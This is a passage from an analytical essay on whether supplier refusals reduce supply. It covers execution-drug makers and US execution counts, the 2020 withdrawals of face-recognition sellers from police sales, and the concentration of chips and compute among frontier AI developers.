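Officials have not identified the seller, and state law bars them from doing so. The lawyers named Pharmaneek, a pharmacy they said they had identified from a badly redacted invoice (Rahman, 2026, *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*). Indiana's pharmacy board was considering suspending Pharmaneek's licence. The lawyers' application described failed inspections by state and federal officials, who allegedly found unlabelled bottles and expired drugs on the shelves. The lawyers also said the prison department paid Pharmaneek one day after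 the board ordered the pharmacy to show why it should not be shut down immediately.

The Indiana Supreme Court voted three to two against stopping the execution, and it went ahead on the planned date. The big manufacturers' refusals had raised the price of the supply and probably lowered its quality, but they had not delayed the execution.

One purchase is weak evidence about a whole market, but this one fits the buyer's incentives. A state that has spent years defending a death sentence in court is unlikely to abandon it over the price of six vials. Its demand elasticity is close to zero, so leakage approaches 100% once anyone is willing to sell.

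### What the execution counts show

Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 20 in 2016, but the timing does not support crediting drug makers with most of the decline. The table uses the Death Penalty Information Center's counts up to 2025. The 2026 figure comes from KSL's *Florida conducts record 20th execution of 2026* (2026), which leaves out a Texas execution planned for the evening of 19 November.

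| Years | Executions in each year | Yearly average | Drug supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 98, 85, 66, 71, 65, 59 | 74 | Thiopental available |
| 2005–2009 | 60, 53, 42, 37, 52 | 49 | Available until production stopped in mid-2009 |
| 2010–2012 | 46, 43, 43 | 44 | Thiopental runs out, states switch to pentobarbital |
| 2013–2016 | 39, 35, 28, 20 | 31 | Pentobarbital restricted, Pfizer's ban in 2016 |
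| 2017–2021 | 23, 25, 22, 17, 11 | 20 | Compounded drugs, federal pentobarbital |
| 2022–2024 | 18, 24, 25 | 22 | Nitrogen from 2024 |
| 2025 | 47 | 47 | No general shortage |
| 2026, to 19 November | 38 | – | No general shortage |

Annual US executions fell by 78 between 1999 and 2016, and 46 of that drop had happened by 2009. The 1999 figure was also unusually high. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 1999* (1999) attributed part of that year's jump to a large number of older cases moving through faster appeals.

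Hospira's exit barely shows in the national figures. Executions averaged 44 a year in 2010–2012, the same as in 2007–2009. The earlier average was somewhat low because states had paused executions for several months while the Supreme Court considered a challenge to the three-drug method, which it upheld in April 2008. But even from 2009 on, executions fell only from 52 to 46 in 2010 and 43 in 2011, as almost every lethal-injection state lost the main drug it used.

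The fall from 43 executions in 2012 to 20 in 2016 is a better candidate for an effect of supply. By then, restrictions covered pentobarbital as well, and old stocks had expired. The distribution of the remaining executions also suggests that supply mattered. Georgia carried out nine of the 20 in 2016, Texas seven and Missouri one, and all three states had settled on a single drug, pentobarbital, which their officials could still get.

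Litigation accounts for some of the rest. Florida and Oklahoma, normally among the states with the most executions, had both halted executions in 2016 because of legal battles. Florida's concerned the role of juries in death sentences, not drugs. Oklahoma's is harder to classify because it arose partly from the state's use of a poor substitute for thiopental.

Texas helps separate the effect of drug supply from other causes of the decline in executions, because it never stopped executing people for lack of drugs. It executed 35 people in 1999 and a record 40 in 2000. From the start of 2016 to mid-August 2026 it executed 73, or about seven a year. That is a drop of about four-fifths, and Texas alone accounts for more than a third of the national decline between 1999 and 2016.

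The main reason is probably that courts were sending fewer people to death row. New death sentences fell from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025, when most juries in capital cases rejected a death sentence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025). Fewer sentences lead to fewer executions only after a long delay, because appeals take so long. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the death penalty, points out that today's executions reflect decisions that prosecutors and juries made decades ago.

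Death row shrank from 3,527 prisoners at the end of 1999 to 2,024 in October 2025. If states had executed the same proportion of these prisoners in 2025 as in 1999, there would have been about 56 executions, rather than the actual 47. By this crude measure, which ignores how long each prisoner had been waiting, the smaller death row explains most of the fall in executions between the two years.

Drug scarcity explains at most roughly a fifth of the fall in annual executions since 1999, and a little under half of the fall since 2009. At the time of Pfizer's ban, reporters listed eleven states where scarcity was an obstacle, besides Florida, Oklahoma and Ohio: Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, Delaware, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee and Wyoming. Those eleven carried out 22 executions in 1999. The national total had halved by the late 2000s, before the shortage,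 which suggests about 11 a year for the group. Ohio had been averaging between three and four. If scarcity had stopped every execution in the eleven states and Ohio, it would have prevented about 15 a year. The true figure is lower because Alabama, for one, kept carrying out executions, although including Oklahoma's halt would raise it somewhat.

### The return of executions, mostly in Florida

The 47 executions of 2025 were the most since 2009, the year Hospira stopped production. Florida carried out 19, which was 40% of the total and more than double its previous record. Ten other states carried out the remaining 28, slightly more than the 25 that nine states carried out in 2024, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025*.

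Florida's share of executions has grown further this year. The state carried out 20 of the 38 executions up to 19 November 2026, or 53%, and planned two more in December. The pace has slowed in the rest of the country, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026) noted in August.

Florida executed 15 people in the nine years from 2016 to 2024. It uses a three-drug injection, the kind of method that Pfizer's ban was supposed to affect most, so the state has evidently found a dependable supply. Executions rose in 2025 because Governor Ron DeSantis signed more death warrants. Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, attributes that year's national rise to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for executions and to state officials who gave in to the pressure. Florida still had 265 people on death row in October 2025, so for years it had been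 limited by politics and law rather than by a shortage of drugs or prisoners.

### Where refusal delayed executions and where it prevented them

How much leakage there was depends on whether we count only thiopental or any drug that would carry out an execution, which is what prisons wanted. The refusals cut off thiopental almost completely, because no approved maker replaced Hospira and the courts blocked imports. But pentobarbital was an adequate substitute within months in Oklahoma and within about a year in much of the country.

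The later refusals lasted longer, and their effect varied widely by state. They barely delayed executions in Texas. Utah, South Carolina and Indiana all resumed executions in 2024 after gaps of more than ten years, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024). Utah's gap is weak evidence, since the state has only six prisoners on death row and would execute few people in any decade. South Carolina is a much clearer case. Officials there could not get drugs for over a decade, until a 2023 law concealing suppliers' identities let them obtain pentobarbital within months. The state executed seven people between September 2024 and November 2025, so the refusals had mostly postponed executions there.

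Other states have also found ways to restart executions. Tennessee paused executions in May 2022 and adopted pentobarbital as its only execution drug in December 2024. Arizona made plans to resume in 2025 after a two-year pause. Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* describes both states as having resolved earlier difficulties, including drug supply.

Ohio comes closest to a real cutoff of drug supply. It executed 53 people between 1999 and January 2014, then announced in 2015 that it would delay all executions until at least 2017 because it could not obtain drugs. It carried out three more in 2017 and 2018 and none since. Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions, citing the difficulty of getting drugs and the risk that manufacturers would stop supplying Ohio's other public services if the state diverted their products to executions.

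At its earlier pace, Ohio would have executed about 45 people from early 2014 to November 2026. If its executions had slowed in line with the national total, it would have executed about 20. It executed three, so between 17 and 42 executions did not happen. No other state could carry them out on Ohio's behalf, so leakage is zero for as long as the halt lasts.

The drug makers are only partly responsible for that. Neighboring Indiana went from no drugs to six vials in less than four weeks once it was willing to pay $275,000 and buy from a seller it would not name. Ohio could presumably have tried the same. A shortage is far more likely to stop a government that is reluctant, or that cares about its relations with drug companies, than one that will pay any price. DeWine's worry about other medicines also points to a kind of leverage that Hospira's exit did not have. A manufacturer that sells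 a state many products can threaten to withhold the ones the state really needs.

Some postponed executions will never take place. Prisoners die of natural causes while they wait, courts overturn sentences, and states have exonerated at least 202 people sentenced to death since 1973. The law can change too. Delaware was short of execution drugs in May 2016. That August, its supreme court struck down the state's death penalty law for reasons unrelated to the shortage, and the prisoners waiting there no longer faced execution.

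## Face recognition: well-known sellers left and others stayed

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for other faces. One-to-one matching checks whether two pictures show the same person, for example to unlock a phone. One-to-many matching searches a whole database, and police mostly use it this way, to identify a suspect from a photo. Between 8 and 11 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to stop selling the technology, either altogether or to US police.

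### What each company gave up

IBM's promise was the broadest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software to anyone. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest such move yet by a big technology firm. But IBM would keep supporting existing clients, according to a report cited in ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. It had also already removed face recognition from its public programming interface in September 2019, nine months before Krishna's announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*.

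Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, for one year and hoped that Congress would use the time to pass rules. It exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a law on it grounded in human rights. He added that the company was not supplying any of them at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

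That statement seems to be true, but Smith's explanation is less convincing. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins list of companies banning facial recognition sales to US police*, Smith credited the company's principles. A week later, the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* described emails from Microsoft's dealings with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. Microsoft had repeatedly urged the agency to buy the software, demonstrated it and trained agency staff. The agency tried it but apparently had not bought it by November 2018, partly because it had seen the FBI criticised for using face recognition. Principles did matter in at least one other case, when Microsoft refused to supply a California police force that wanted face recognition in its body and car cameras.

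Microsoft thus gave up sales it might have made later, and IBM kept its existing clients. Amazon was the only one of the three that clearly had police customers to turn away. An earlier ACLU release, *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, showed Amazon helping government agencies from Oregon to Florida set up Rekognition. Courthouse News reported that it was still unclear a year after the pause began how many police forces used it.

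### Who was selling to the police

A Georgetown University researcher told the Wall Street Journal that little-known companies held most police contracts. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed the newspaper's figures. Clearview AI, a US start-up, had 2,400 police customers in the US and Canada, and the Japanese company NEC had 20. Idemia, a French firm, worked with the New York police and the State Department. Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security had a handful of US police customers each.

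These figures don't give market shares. Clearview's 2,400 were active accounts, and at least some were free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* reported that some police departments bought NEC's algorithms through resellers such as DataWorks Plus, so NEC's 20 probably understates its reach. It also reported that Clearview, NEC, Ayonix, iOmniscient and the German company Cognitec intended to keep selling to police. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that the three companies that had left were innovators but "not very significant players in the product market".

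Some agencies did not need a seller. The FBI had built its own system, and other government bodies could use it or develop their own, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight noted in *What Comes After Big Tech’s Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?*

Yet the same article described IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as three of the largest companies that sell face recognition software. Their overall size doesn't show how much of this software they sold, but a hurried reader could easily think that the main suppliers had left. By its own account, Microsoft sold none to US police, even though its name was in the headlines.

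We might also expect famous firms to leave markets where they are minor sellers. Amazon and Microsoft could give up police sales with little loss because those sales were a tiny part of their business. For the specialists, Ingelbrecht said, face recognition was "their bread and butter". Hospira had also given up little, but it was prisons' only approved source of thiopental, whereas police had many sellers to choose from besides Amazon.

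### Why the others could fill the gap

NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In December 2019 it published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which it described as a majority of the industry. Fewer could do one-to-many searches, but the number was growing.

- In September 2019 the one-to-many test covered 51 companies and a university, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*.
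- The update of February 2020 added results from 31 developers, of which eleven were new to that test, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) records. One was Imperial College London.
- By 2022 the total had reached 105 developers, by the count in Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?*.
- In 2024 it was 158, according to Incode, an identity-checking company that took part.

Newcomers were still joining the one-to-one test in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a Vietnamese telecoms firm entered for the first time that month.

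These totals overstate how many suppliers a police department can choose from, because they include universities, firms that may since have given up and firms that have probably never sold to an American police force. A count of developers also cannot rule out concentration, because one company could have most of the customers. But it does show that many organisations could build the core of the product.

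Entering the market was easy partly because developers could start with free tools. Ayonix's chief executive said most of the industry trained its systems with TensorFlow, Google's open-source software library, and with neural network designs from Google. The remark was a criticism of competitors, whose systems Ayonix claimed to outperform. Developers could also find photographs on the internet. Clearview had collected 3 billion, and Twitter, Google and Facebook responded with letters telling it to stop. Sellers also didn't need approval from a regulator like the FDA, and US law placed few restrictions on the technology.

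For many searches, the police already had the pictures, which were the hardest part to get. A 2016 Georgetown study found that nearly half of American adults were in a police face recognition database, partly because police had agreements for access to driver's licence photos. A department with its own pictures can switch software. Clearview would have been harder to replace, because its customers were also buying access to its pictures. If any one seller's withdrawal could have made a difference to US police in 2020, it was probably Clearview's.

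Nor did the buyers have to settle for worse software. NIST found wide differences in accuracy, so a long list of developers does not mean a long list of good products. But NEC's algorithm was among the most accurate in NIST's tests, and NEC stayed. Microsoft had finished near the top in 2018, while Amazon had never submitted an algorithm. (POGO and Biometric Update disagree on whether IBM had.)

### What became of the promises

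In June 2020 Amazon announced a moratorium on police use of Rekognition, but within about two weeks its terms of service limited the ban to criminal investigations, as Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived copies. Amazon made the moratorium indefinite in May 2021. In May 2026 the terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, still barred police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons.

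The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must review any match before the agency takes action on it that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of the technology. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency, so it apparently still allows federal investigators to use the technology.

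In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find items such as weapons, explosives and nudity in images and videos. Rekognition can do that without comparing faces, and the FBI would not say whether it had access to the face features. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, Amazon did not answer directly. It said that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. A former employee has also accused Amazon in a lawsuit of selling Rekognition to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise.

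Microsoft tightened some of its rules. It began requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition. From 30 June 2023, as it had announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, it cut off existing customers whose uses it had not approved. The 2025 code of conduct for Microsoft's AI services bars police worldwide from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

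But the code's general ban applies only to "a state or local police department in the United States", which leaves out federal agencies. Its wording therefore doesn't cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement, to which Amazon had pitched Rekognition by 2018, and Amazon's moratorium apparently doesn't either. POGO asked in June 2020 whether the companies' promises covered federal agencies. Six years later, the companies' published terms suggest that they mostly do not.

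### How much of the supply others replaced

Here the capability is one-to-many face search and the buyer is a US state or local police department. The leakage formula depends on the other suppliers' market share (*s*), their supply elasticity (*η*) and the size of the buyers' demand elasticity (*ε*). Nobody seems to have measured these for face recognition, so the values below are guesses meant to cover the plausible range.

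| Case | *s* | *η* | *ε* | Leakage | Share withdrawn | Fall in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low leakage | 0.90 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 10% | 2.2% |
| Middle | 0.95 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 5% | 0.3% |
| High leakage | 0.99 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1% | 0.02% |

A withdrawn share of 10% is a high estimate, given Ingelbrecht's judgement and Microsoft's lack of customers. The supply elasticities are high because a software company can serve another police force without building a factory, although it still has to win the contract and install the system. The demand elasticities allow for some departments that would go without face recognition. For example, a sheriff's office that had tried Rekognition because it already used Amazon's cloud might not have looked for a specialist supplier.

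Leakage was therefore probably between about 0.8 and nearly 1. Even at 0.8, police lost only about 2% of their supply. Departments that already used NEC or Clearview had no delay, and Amazon's former customers waited only as long as it took to buy from someone else.

In the middle case, a replacement about 6% more harmful would have cancelled the direct benefit. When Smith announced Microsoft's policy, he warned that responsible companies might cede the market to firms "not prepared to make a stand". A department that moved from Rekognition to Clearview could search billions of scraped pictures of people who had never been arrested. One that moved to NEC may have got a more accurate product, and NIST found no detectable demographic bias in one of NEC's algorithms. But accuracy in tests did not prevent mistakes in use. An NEC algorithm was one of two in the Michigan system behind what the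 ACLU believed was the country's first known wrongful arrest involving face recognition.

The drug makers' refusals were far more effective because regulators kept new sellers out, stocks expired and foreign governments restricted exporters that wanted to sell. None of these constraints applied to face recognition. A police department's software did not expire when Amazon changed its policy, and companies from Japan, Germany and France were free to sell to American police. A department that wanted a replacement could sign an ordinary contract with an established company.

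### Effects on law and public debate

The sellers' withdrawal barely reduced supply, but it could still have made it easier to pass laws against police use of face recognition. Such a law reduces demand for every seller's product, so police switching to other sellers is no longer the problem. A few extra city bans could easily have mattered more than the small direct loss of supply.

Some people thought the companies' withdrawals could help bring about regulation. The Next Web ran the headline *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020). A sociologist at the University of Essex who had studied face recognition trials by London's police thought IBM's exit made it harder to call regulation "anti-innovation". Later that June, Boston banned city use of the technology, and on 25 June four members of Congress introduced a bill for a moratorium on government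 use.

The timing is poor evidence that the companies caused any of this, because the protests were pushing companies and lawmakers in the same direction. San Francisco had passed its ban in 2019, and bills to restrict face recognition in public housing and to require warrants for it also came before the withdrawals. Michigan Public (2020) reported that congressional Democrats were already seeking limits on federal police use, as part of a wider police reform bill, when the three companies acted. Crediting the companies would require more specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed sides because of them.

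The companies also had views on what the law should permit. POGO accused Microsoft of promoting weak rules in the states, and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, suspected Amazon of offering to help Congress so that its own lawyers could write the legislation. A company that leaves a market "until there is a law" gains a say in the debate, which it can use to argue for a law that lets it back in.

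When Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end, Congress had not passed the hoped-for rules on police face recognition and did not seem close to doing so, though states and cities had adopted bans and restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. In 2026, Microsoft still told customers in *What is the Azure Face service?* that its ban on US police use would last until strong regulation was in place.

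## Who can train a frontier model

A frontier developer depends on a chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Chip factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan, use those machines to make processors designed by Nvidia, Google and others. Large technology companies install the processors in data centres and rent many of them to AI developers. Any supplier in the chain can refuse its customers, and a refusal is hardest to get round where there are the fewest suppliers.

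| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration | Whom they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Only maker of the machines for the most advanced chips | Chip factories |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | TSMC has 72% of contract manufacturing for all kinds of chip | Chip designers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | These five design the vast majority of AI chips | Data centre owners |
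| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | These five own 71% of AI compute | AI developers |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, leading Chinese developers | The five US developers use perhaps 40–50% of AI compute | Users |

### The layers above the developers

Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. It sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 380 the year before. If ASML refused to sell any more, the machines already in factories would keep running for a while, but they need servicing and upgrades, which gives the company some hold over them. That work brought in about a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales.

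The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chip manufacturing at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research put it at 73%, with Samsung second at 6.9% in the following quarter. These figures include chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, because Samsung's newest process still yields too few working chips to win many advanced orders. China's SMIC was closing in on Samsung by mid-2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

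Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) suggests. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, cites a figure of 90% for that share in 2023, but some AI chips are not GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, give it computing power equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a fifth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Google could therefore keep training models if Nvidia refused to supply it, but a refusal by TSMC would do much more harm, because TSMC makes TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips.

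Ownership of data centres is also concentrated. The five largest US owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These owners have power over developers that rent from them. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and might put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, wrote that SpaceX could reclaim them if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause.

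*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and full account of why compute can be governed. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can deny people access to them, and inspectors can count them. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and count. The paper's argument also depends on how few firms make advanced chips.

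That argument is about the power that governments, or companies high in the supply chain, could exert through chips. A developer that holds back a model uses none of that power, because it refuses only its own users while the chip factories and data centres keep supplying its competitors. Even a refusal higher in the chain would work slowly, because it would stop new chips but leave existing ones running.

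### How much compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI began its May 2026 estimate with the chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Some were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. If it takes two, about 12 million were.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute from the company's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Dividing that capacity by the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably used gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or between 10% and 15% of the world total. OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 leads to a similar number. The estimate could be up to 30% too high if the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment. It also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to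 sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add about 25%.

Compute use by Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories is harder to estimate. Together the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it to select advertisements and videos or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. To reach its total of under half for the five developers, Epoch AI guessed that each of the two laboratories uses about half of its parent company's chips.

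In September Epoch AI published separate estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

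The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were in operation, but 51% if only 12 million were. The share is therefore probably under half.

Other users had between 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents, several times what OpenAI had. They included smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and businesses that use AI for images, biology or recommendations. So there were enough chips to support more frontier developers than there are now. But a newcomer couldn't easily gather them, because they are scattered across many sites and their owners have promised much of the capacity to other customers in long contracts.

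### Where compute goes when a developer gives it up

In May 2026 the frontier developer xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, another frontier developer. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI puts that at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. The lease added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at that date.

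xAI was not holding back. It had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, because of slow links and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. It kept training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2, as a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) confirms. The prospectus called the lease a chance to make money from unused capacity, and SpaceX expected to sign more such contracts, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By September, Google was renting from SpaceX as well.

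xAI's motive made no difference to where the chips went. If it had left Colossus 1 empty because it thought its next model was too dangerous to train, SpaceX would have had the same reason to find a tenant.

SpaceX also told the US financial regulator in a letter that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which quotes the letter, SpaceX was arguing that it need not publish the contracts because its business did not depend on Anthropic. It therefore had an interest in making replacement sound easy. But the rental price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which supports its claim.

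A rented data centre can take months to pass from one AI company to another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that, under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. They had also agreed not to cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, with 90 days' notice after that. If Anthropic gave up these chips today, a competitor might have to wait until April or later to rent them from SpaceX.

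Anthropic's contracts with the big cloud companies bind it more tightly. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity as they deliver it, whether or not it uses the chips, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). In principle, a developer with contracts like these could keep compute from its rivals by paying for the chips and leaving them idle, much as Harstad's coalition would buy coal deposits and leave them in the ground. Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was about 7% of the world's operating total on the 16 million estimate, so idling all of it would noticeably reduce the compute in use.

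It would also probably ruin the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. If a developer in that position cancelled a training run, it would almost certainly use the chips to serve customers or to train something else. Holding back one model would then not reduce the world's AI compute, and might not reduce the developer's either.

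Giving up chips still has some effect, because a competitor needs time to move its work onto them and may get less out of them if its researchers are weaker. But the compute a developer gives up isn't lost to the world, since competitors can use it.

### How many developers are near the frontier

A company needs more than chips to reach the frontier. Meta had more compute than SpaceXAI, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) described it as struggling to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Some developers compete worldwide with fewer resources, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the leading Chinese laboratories as examples. It leaves them out of its figures for now because its researchers know the US industry better. The table above therefore shows the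 five developers with the most compute among those Epoch AI has measured, not everyone who can train a strong model.

The OECD defines the economic frontier as the cheapest language models on sale at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, though a model typically stays there for only a few months. Behind the frontier, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

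The OECD's count of eight is not a count of frontier developers as defined here, because a cheap model of middling quality can be on the line. The count is too high for a buyer who wants the best model at any price, but it is closer to the relevant number for a criminal group that needs a fixed capability on a small budget. Even the 47 may include some adequate suppliers for such a group.

All or nearly all of the leading models come from the US or China. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75% in late 2025, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Those shares are rough, because the chips the paper counts for the US, China and the other G7 countries total only 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's world total. If China's share is about right, it had some 2.4 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's figures. That is more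 than OpenAI used, but Chinese developers had to share it with each other and with every other Chinese business that runs AI.

China also has the best start on a separate supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC has chip factories, and US controls on chip exports give Chinese developers a reason to buy from them. If a US developer held back, all of these companies would still be free to continue.

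The cost of training keeps most other organisations out. Abecassis and colleagues projected how much the leading developer would spend on its largest single training run and on the cluster of chips and equipment behind it:

| Year | Largest training run | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
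| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projected cost of the largest training run multiplies by about 2.4 each year, and the run is the smaller part of what a developer spends. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 alone, almost nine times the projected cost of that year's largest run.

No university and few start-ups can pay such sums, but the biggest technology companies easily can. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest US technology firms will invest $660 billion in 2026, about 32 times the projected price of the largest cluster in 2028. Some of those firms are not among the leading developers today, but they could afford to try if a leader stepped back.

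### Whether concentration will grow

There are good reasons to expect fewer frontier developers. Training a model is a large one-time expense, while serving another customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can spread that expense most widely. Abecassis and colleagues think this pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The OECD adds that leading developers can learn from their users' data, and that companies that own data centres, models and popular software can favour their own products. Using AI to improve AI could widen the leaders' advantage further.

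According to Epoch AI, OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of that stock, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. That would leave much less compute for anyone else who wanted to train a frontier model.

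Once two companies use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI expects this limit to slow the growth of frontier compute within a few years unless the economy changes dramatically. Other developers would then find it easier to catch up.

Prices and turnover also suggest a more open market. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, discuss work by Abbott and Marar, who argue that open data, artificial data and better algorithms let small firms compete, and that a small model trained on the right data can beat a large one. The usual example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the leading models with much less compute. Marty and Warin disagree, arguing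 that DeepSeek's methods reduced the compute a developer needs but did not remove the advantage of having more, since a large developer can adopt the same methods.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different models. The number of firms that can pay for the largest training run may well shrink to three or four, while dozens can train a model as good as the best one from a year or two earlier. More concentration would help a developer that wanted to withhold the newest capability, since fewer competitors would have to do the same, but it would do little to keep older capabilities scarce.

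### Comparison with drug makers and face recognition sellers

| | Execution drug makers | Face recognition sellers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One approved maker of thiopental, later one of injectable pentobarbital | 105 developers in NIST's tests by 2022 | Five US developers with the most compute, plus leading Chinese ones |
| Barriers to entry | Drug approval, though compounding pharmacies avoid it | Low, with free tools and no licence | High, with costs in the billions, but falling for any fixed capability |
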